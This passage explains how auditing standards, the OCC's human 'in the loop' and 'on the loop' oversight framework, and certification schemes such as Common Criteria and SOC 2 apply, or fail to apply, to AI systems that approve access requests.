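
Under the relevant US auditing standard, an auditor may not need to repeat an earlier test of a fully automated control in full if the control hasn't changed since and the company properly controls changes to its software. This makes sense for a fixed rule that gives the same answer every time, but it suits a language model badly because the model may answer identical requests differently and the supplier may update it. A company that expects AI to make its audits cheaper could therefore face more testing.

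In November, the OCC issued a framework to guide US bank examiners. It distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from one "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the choice between them may depend on the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, how reversible its actions are and how many it takes. A bank could therefore discuss an AI approver for practice data with its examiner without having to defend the lack of prior human approval as a breach of the framework. The framework also suggests monitoring for rare events that could do serious harm, as well as average performance. However, it is only guidance, and banks are still subject to binding security rules.

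### No certificate for an AI approver

No recognised standard appears to exist for certifying that an AI system is fit to make access decisions. The six agencies acknowledge that the relevant standards are immature. Ordinary access approval isn't a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, so the Act's formal checks don't apply to it.

Suppliers can still present other certificates that don't show whether a model makes good access decisions. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products, a laboratory can check that a product enforces the access rules its maker has specified. This is useful for an enforcement point, but it doesn't show whether a model can recognise a false reason for requesting access. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a supplier's own controls, including how the supplier authorises its staff to use its systems. (This "SOC" is unrelated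 to a security operations centre.) A supplier with faultless controls over its own staff's access could still sell a model that wrongly grants one request in 20.

These certificates don't include how many bad requests the system received in testing, how many it granted, or who wrote the requests. A buyer can ask the supplier for these details. If the supplier wrote all the requests, the buyer still needs an independent test.
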